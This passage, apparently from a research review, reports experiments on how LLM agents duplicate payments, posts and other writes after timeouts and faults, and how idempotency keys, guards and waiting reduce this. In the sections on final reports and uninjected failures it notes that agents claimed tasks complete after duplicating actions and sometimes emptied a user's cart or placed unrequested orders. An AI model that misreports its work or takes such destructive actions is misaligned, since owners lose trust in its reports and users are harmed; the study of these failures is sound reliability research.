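The first two rows support the view that better models will suffice. Frontier models usually checked whether the request had taken effect before retrying, but they still retried when necessary. When the request had never executed, agents completed the task in 99% of trials and duplicated an action in 0.6%.

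Checking before a retry does not prevent a duplicate if the first request commits after the check. In one trial, claude-opus-5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement, and posted it again. The first request then went through, 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed.

Models still differ in how often they duplicate late commits. The best, gpt-6-astra, duplicated 25% of them, and grok-4.7 duplicated 72%. In a trial with the same task and fault as the LinkedIn example, gpt-6-astra listed the posts and then consulted the operator, and the announcement appeared only once. A better model can therefore avoid many of these duplicates, but it does so by consulting the operator when it can't determine on its own whether the action went through.

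With redelivery, all eight models in the table had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%. Only an idempotency key on the original request could have prevented these duplicates, and only two of LIMBO's eleven non-idempotent write types accept one. The rate therefore reflects the mix of writes in the sandbox much more than the models' behavior. If half the tested writes had been safe to repeat, the rate would have been about 50%.

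According to Li, Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) found worse behaviour in an earlier comparison. Sun gave five models identical timeouts, some of which hid a successful action, in tasks built from 81 software-engineering templates. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. LIMBO's agents could nearly always look up their earlier actions or ask someone, and they were instructed to ensure exactly-once behaviour. These differences, or the choice of models, may explain much of the gap.

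### Dividing the credit between model and service

Li also estimated how much each factor contributes to duplicates. The method starts with a regression that predicts whether a trial contains a duplicate from the model, the type of fault and the tool contract. A common measure of how well such a regression fits is McFadden's pseudo-R²,

1 − ln L / ln L₀,

where L is the probability that the regression assigns to the observed results, and L₀ is the probability under a version that gives every trial the same chance of a duplicate. Adding a factor improves the fit, but by an amount that depends on which factors are already included. The Shapley method therefore adds the three factors in all six possible orders and averages the improvement from each. Dividing by the total improvement gives each factor's share.

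| | Faults that a read-back can resolve | Faults that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Share due to the model | 53% | 8% |
| Share due to the tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Share due to the type of fault | 18% | 10% |
| Trials with a duplicate | 11% | 66% |

The first column covers lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and partial batches, and the second covers late commits and redelivery. The quality of the model matters most when an agent can find out what happened, but when it can't, the most important factor is whether the service accepts a key.

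These shares depend on Li's selection of models and tools. In the framework experiment, which used only frontier models, the model's share on resolvable faults fell to 39% because the models behaved so similarly. Including gpt-4.1, which duplicated 83% of writes with those faults, would probably have raised that share. The 81% is also partly a result of the test design, since redelivery makes up a large part of that column and no model can respond to it. The table is good evidence that the answer differs between the two groups of faults, but the exact percentages mean little outside LIMBO.

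### Remedies that leave the service unchanged

The next table shows exactly-once success for four models under different remedies, across all faulty trials in this experiment. The services are the standard ones, most of which don't accept keys.

| Remedy | gpt-6-sol | claude-opus-5.5 | gemini-3.8-flash | mai-code-1.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Advice on retries in the prompt | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% |
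| Software checks before an identical retry | 78% | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Automatic client retries | 51% | 51% | 51% | 48% |
| Software that can see requests in progress | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

Automatic retries did by far the most damage. The client resent a request up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, without involving the model. Average success fell from 72% to 50%, and the differences between models almost disappeared, because a strong model's checks don't help if the client has already sent the payment again.

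A developer who tracked only speed and completed tasks would have good reason to turn the same retries on. Agents still completed nearly every task, made 6.6 tool calls on average instead of 8.7, and finished in 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7. When Li limited the retries to rate limits and temporary refusals (HTTP statuses 429 and 503), success was the same as without retries. In LIMBO, neither status ever follows a completed write, but a developer would have to confirm that this is also true of a real service.

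In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found similar damage when software retried after every error. They dropped the acknowledgement of a write in twelve workflows and counted duplicates in 53% of trials with two small open-weight models and 66% with gemini-3.8-flash. In LIMBO, where the same model decided whether to retry, it duplicated actions in only 14% of resolvable faults. The tasks differ too, but the gap suggests that the 66% reflects the retry rule more than the model's judgment.

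The software check in the third row is Li's version of the wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues. It barely helped because Li's agents mostly checked already, unlike the baseline in Mansoor and colleagues' experiment.

In addition to that check, the guard attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks again after the documented lag, and flags unknown outcomes to the model. It also blocks a repeat that nobody can verify and prompts the model to consult the operator. This brought the weakest of the four models up to the level of the others. The result supports the framework view and shows that good software can replace good judgment where a check can determine whether an action went through.

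But with the guard, gpt-6-sol's exactly-once success fell slightly, from 79% to 76%. The model consulted the operator less often after it was told that the guard would check before any retry, and this lowered its success because the guard could not see a late commit either.

The last row shows the most that any software on the caller's side could do. Li gave this version information that real software would not have, including whether a timed-out request would still take effect. It averaged 87%. Of the 105 trials in which it still allowed a duplicate, 95% involved redelivery of a write that didn't accept a key.

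### Do frameworks matter?

Agents duplicated actions in 27% to 30% of trials in the three production frameworks, compared with 26% in Li's simple loop. The choice of framework explained 3% of the variation on resolvable faults and none on the others, although Li had predicted at least 10%. Sah and colleagues also found almost no difference between LangGraph and a plain loop, which recovered in 46% and 47% of trials, respectively.

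This seems to conflict with the 22-point loss from automatic retries, since a framework could include such retries. The likely explanation is that the frameworks Li tested mostly left the handling of failed calls to the model. Li also gave every framework the same instructions and restricted it to the sandbox's tools, which removed some of the differences between them. The result shows only that these frameworks behave alike under those conditions, so a framework's retry policy may still matter.

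### Waiting for the first request to finish

An agent can avoid duplicating an action that takes effect late if it waits long enough before checking for it. Li tested software that intercepts an identical retry and holds it until a set time, plus the documented lag, has passed since the original request. The software then checks for the action and sends the retry only if the action is missing. The original request took effect after 90 seconds in one set of trials and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in another.

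| Policy | Success, fixed delay | Minutes per trial | Success, varying delay | Minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
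| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

When the delay was fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than keys and took less than a minute longer than doing nothing. If a service guaranteed a maximum delay, waiting would be an excellent remedy.

The varying delays followed a log-uniform distribution, in which a delay of one to two minutes is as likely as one of thirty to sixty. The chance that a delay is no longer than Δ seconds is

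ln(Δ/40) / ln(7200/40).

Each doubling of the wait therefore covers only another 13% of delays. A one-hour wait covers 87% by this formula, and it covered 82% of the delays that Li drew at random. Even the software with perfect information about requests in progress took 19.5 minutes per trial, because it had to wait for slow requests to finish.

Li chose this distribution, so the success rates for particular waits don't carry over to real services. The longest possible delay was two hours, so waiting that long would have covered every case. If a service's delays had no upper limit, some risk would remain after any wait. For a payment service whose delays normally last seconds, five minutes might be more than enough.

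### Keys on every write

Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key, and documented the new option in the tool descriptions. With no other change, the duplicate rate across all faulty trials fell from 28% to 4%. The table breaks this down for the same four models.

| Services and software | Lost acknowledgement | Server error | Late commit | Partial batch | Redelivery |
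|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard services | 9% | 21% | 61% | 25% | 74% |
| Standard services with the guard | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 74% |
| Keys on every write | 4% | 6% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| Keys on every write with the guard | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment tests whether agents use keys, not whether keys work, because the simulated services always honour a reused key. Agents used them in 98% of faulty trials without being told to. This matters for the contract view, because keys can prevent duplicates only if models use them. With keys and the guard together, exactly-once success reached 99%. The remaining late-commit duplicates probably arose because the guard kept the key the model supplied on its retry, even when it differed from the one on the original call.

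When Li ran gpt-5.6-sol in the simple loop and the three frameworks, the duplicate rate fell from 35–37% to zero in all four, with no changes to the frameworks.

*IdempotencyBench*, by Sanjana Gopnal Swamy (2026), reaches a similar conclusion using scripted agents. As Li describes it, the study counts duplicates in a hidden ledger and argues that acting exactly once depends on the software that executes requests, rather than on prompting. Scripted agents can't show how a model will behave, but Li's trials with real models confirm one of the study's observations, that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries.

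UndoBench offers stronger support because it also compares partial and full adoption with real models. It mainly measures the share of tasks recovered after a fault, counting only those that the agent could complete without one. The client attached keys to every write, but at first only three of the twelve workflows had a service that recognised them. With this partial adoption, Gemini-3.8-flash and GLM-5.2 recovered 33% of tasks. When all twelve services recognised keys, the models recovered 97% and duplicated nothing. Most of the 21 remaining failures came from empty or invalid model replies before any tool call.

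Sah and colleagues also interrupted four workflows partway through a write, using services that did not recognise keys. Agents that retried with keys recovered none of the tasks, while software that checked first recovered 26%. This result doesn't show what a working key would have achieved. In Li's sandbox, an interrupted batch with a key resumes where it stopped, and no duplicates occurred. Developers would have to build that behaviour into a real service, which takes more work than rejecting a repeated request.

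The results support the contract view for faults that no check can resolve, but they depend on services adopting keys. Li suggests tool protocols standardise a key argument, require a way to look up every write, and have services document their delays. Until they do, an agent's owner can only choose among caller-side remedies or avoid unprotected tools.

### What a framework adds to keys

Even if every service accepted idempotency keys, someone would still need to find out whether an interrupted action had happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this by replaying 96 stored model replies through an agent framework and interrupting it at chosen points. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

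The full framework kept a record of each action, sent keys to a service that recognised them, and checked with the service after a crash. On each system, it repeated none of the actions in 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Xu then removed one part at a time:

- Without its record of actions, the framework still caused no duplicates, but it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials. The full version recovered in all 300.
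- Without the check after a crash, it again caused no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine that the action had taken place.

A key can prevent a second payment to a supplier but still leave the agent's owner unsure whether the first went through. The owner can find out from the framework's record and a query to the service, which is a good reason to build both.

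With this protection, Xu's full framework handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It marked an action as finished only if it could save evidence of it, so when Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated service, and the slowdown would be much less noticeable for a payment that takes seconds.

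### When an agent has no way to check

Frontier models in LIMBO duplicated fewer writes when the service offered no read-back, because they usually asked the operator, who had the true answer. When a read-back was available, they used it in 96% of trials if it was current and 89% if it lagged, and then relied on its result, which could not show a request still in progress.

This supports keeping the check and asking a person when it can't show whether the action went through. With a current read-back, frontier models handled almost every lost acknowledgement correctly, and removing the check would have sent all those cases to a person.

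The operator's answers may also matter less than the agent's decision to stop and ask. In a separate test, Li had the operator never respond, and the duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered. Agents apparently did not take the silence as permission to retry. But both rates include many faults for which agents had no need to ask, so they are only weak evidence.

### Instructions, documentation and final reports

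The instruction to do everything exactly once prevented some duplicates in these trials. When Li removed it and repeated trials with six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on resolvable faults and from 58% to 71% on late commits. The increase on resolvable faults was larger for weaker models, from 29% to 51%, than for frontier models, from 4% to 7%. People rarely tell an assistant to pay an invoice exactly once, so the rates in the main experiment are probably too low for everyday requests.

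Statements about lag in the tool descriptions also helped. When Li removed them, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent did not help; the rate with it was 24%. Agents seem to benefit more from facts they can act on, such as how long to wait, than from a general caution.

The wording around a key can also affect whether a model chooses the correct one. Liu and colleagues extended their test of misleading labels with three new phrases for an invalid "recovery key" and three neutral descriptions of the same string. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the correct key in 27 of 120 decisions with the misleading phrases and in 113 of 120 with the neutral ones.

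Agents showed no sign of being more careful with actions they could not undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of trials and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People can't rely on an agent's final report to catch duplicate actions, because agents usually said the task was complete even after duplicating something. Tests that check only the end result can also miss duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov report that, in a study by Mohammadi and colleagues, the scoring program of a customer-service benchmark accepted a duplicated refund.

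### How much weight LIMBO can bear

LIMBO puts a fault into almost every trial, so its percentages describe what happens after a fault, not how often agents duplicate actions in daily use. Estimating the everyday rate also requires the frequency of each fault, which nobody has published for agents' tools. Suppose that in 10,000 writes without keys, 100 acknowledgements are lost and 10 requests commit late. At LIMBO's rates for frontier models, the lost acknowledgements would lead to about 0.5 duplicates and the late commits to about 5.6, so the rarer fault would cause most of the duplicates.

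The services are simulations, though their rules follow common practice. They have only twelve task templates, and trials of the same task tend to turn out alike, so the number of trials overstates the amount of independent evidence. Li accounts for this in the error margins, which are wide. For example, claude-opus-5.5 duplicated 68% of late commits, with a 95% interval from 51% to 82%.

Li registered six hypotheses before the main experiment, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Some failed, including the prediction about frameworks. Li also expected the guard to cut duplicates to 2% or less in every framework, but with the standard services the rate stayed at 28% or 29%.

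Li added several of the most important analyses after registering the study, including the tests of waiting, of keys on every write and of removing the exactly-once instruction, as well as the division of faults into resolvable and unresolvable. The registered analysis combined the two groups of faults and found that the type of fault accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the tool contract for 36% and the model for 9%. The division is still convincing because it follows from what a read-back can show, not from a search for patterns in the data. The drop from 28% to 4% is also too large to depend on the choice of statistical method. Other researchers should repeat the smaller effects, such as the guard's harm to gpt-6-sol, before anyone designs around them.

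### Failures that nobody injected

Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures in recorded AppWorld runs, in which an agent's code stopped with an error after some of its writes had succeeded. They sampled 200 cases and could judge the recovery in 143 where the database confirmed an earlier write. Thirty of those recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated the rate at about 25%, with an interval from 16% to 34%.

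No replies to these agents were lost, and the effects of their earlier writes were visible in the services, but many agents still repeated the writes. The rate was 15% for models released in 2025 and 2026 and 30% for older ones. However, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for nearly all the cases in the newer group, so the comparison is poor evidence that models are improving.

Twenty of the thirty harmful recoveries duplicated an action. In four others, the agent destroyed existing data, for instance by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled before the run. In the remaining six, it made a new but incorrect write, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. An idempotency key would not have blocked that order, because it didn't repeat an earlier request.
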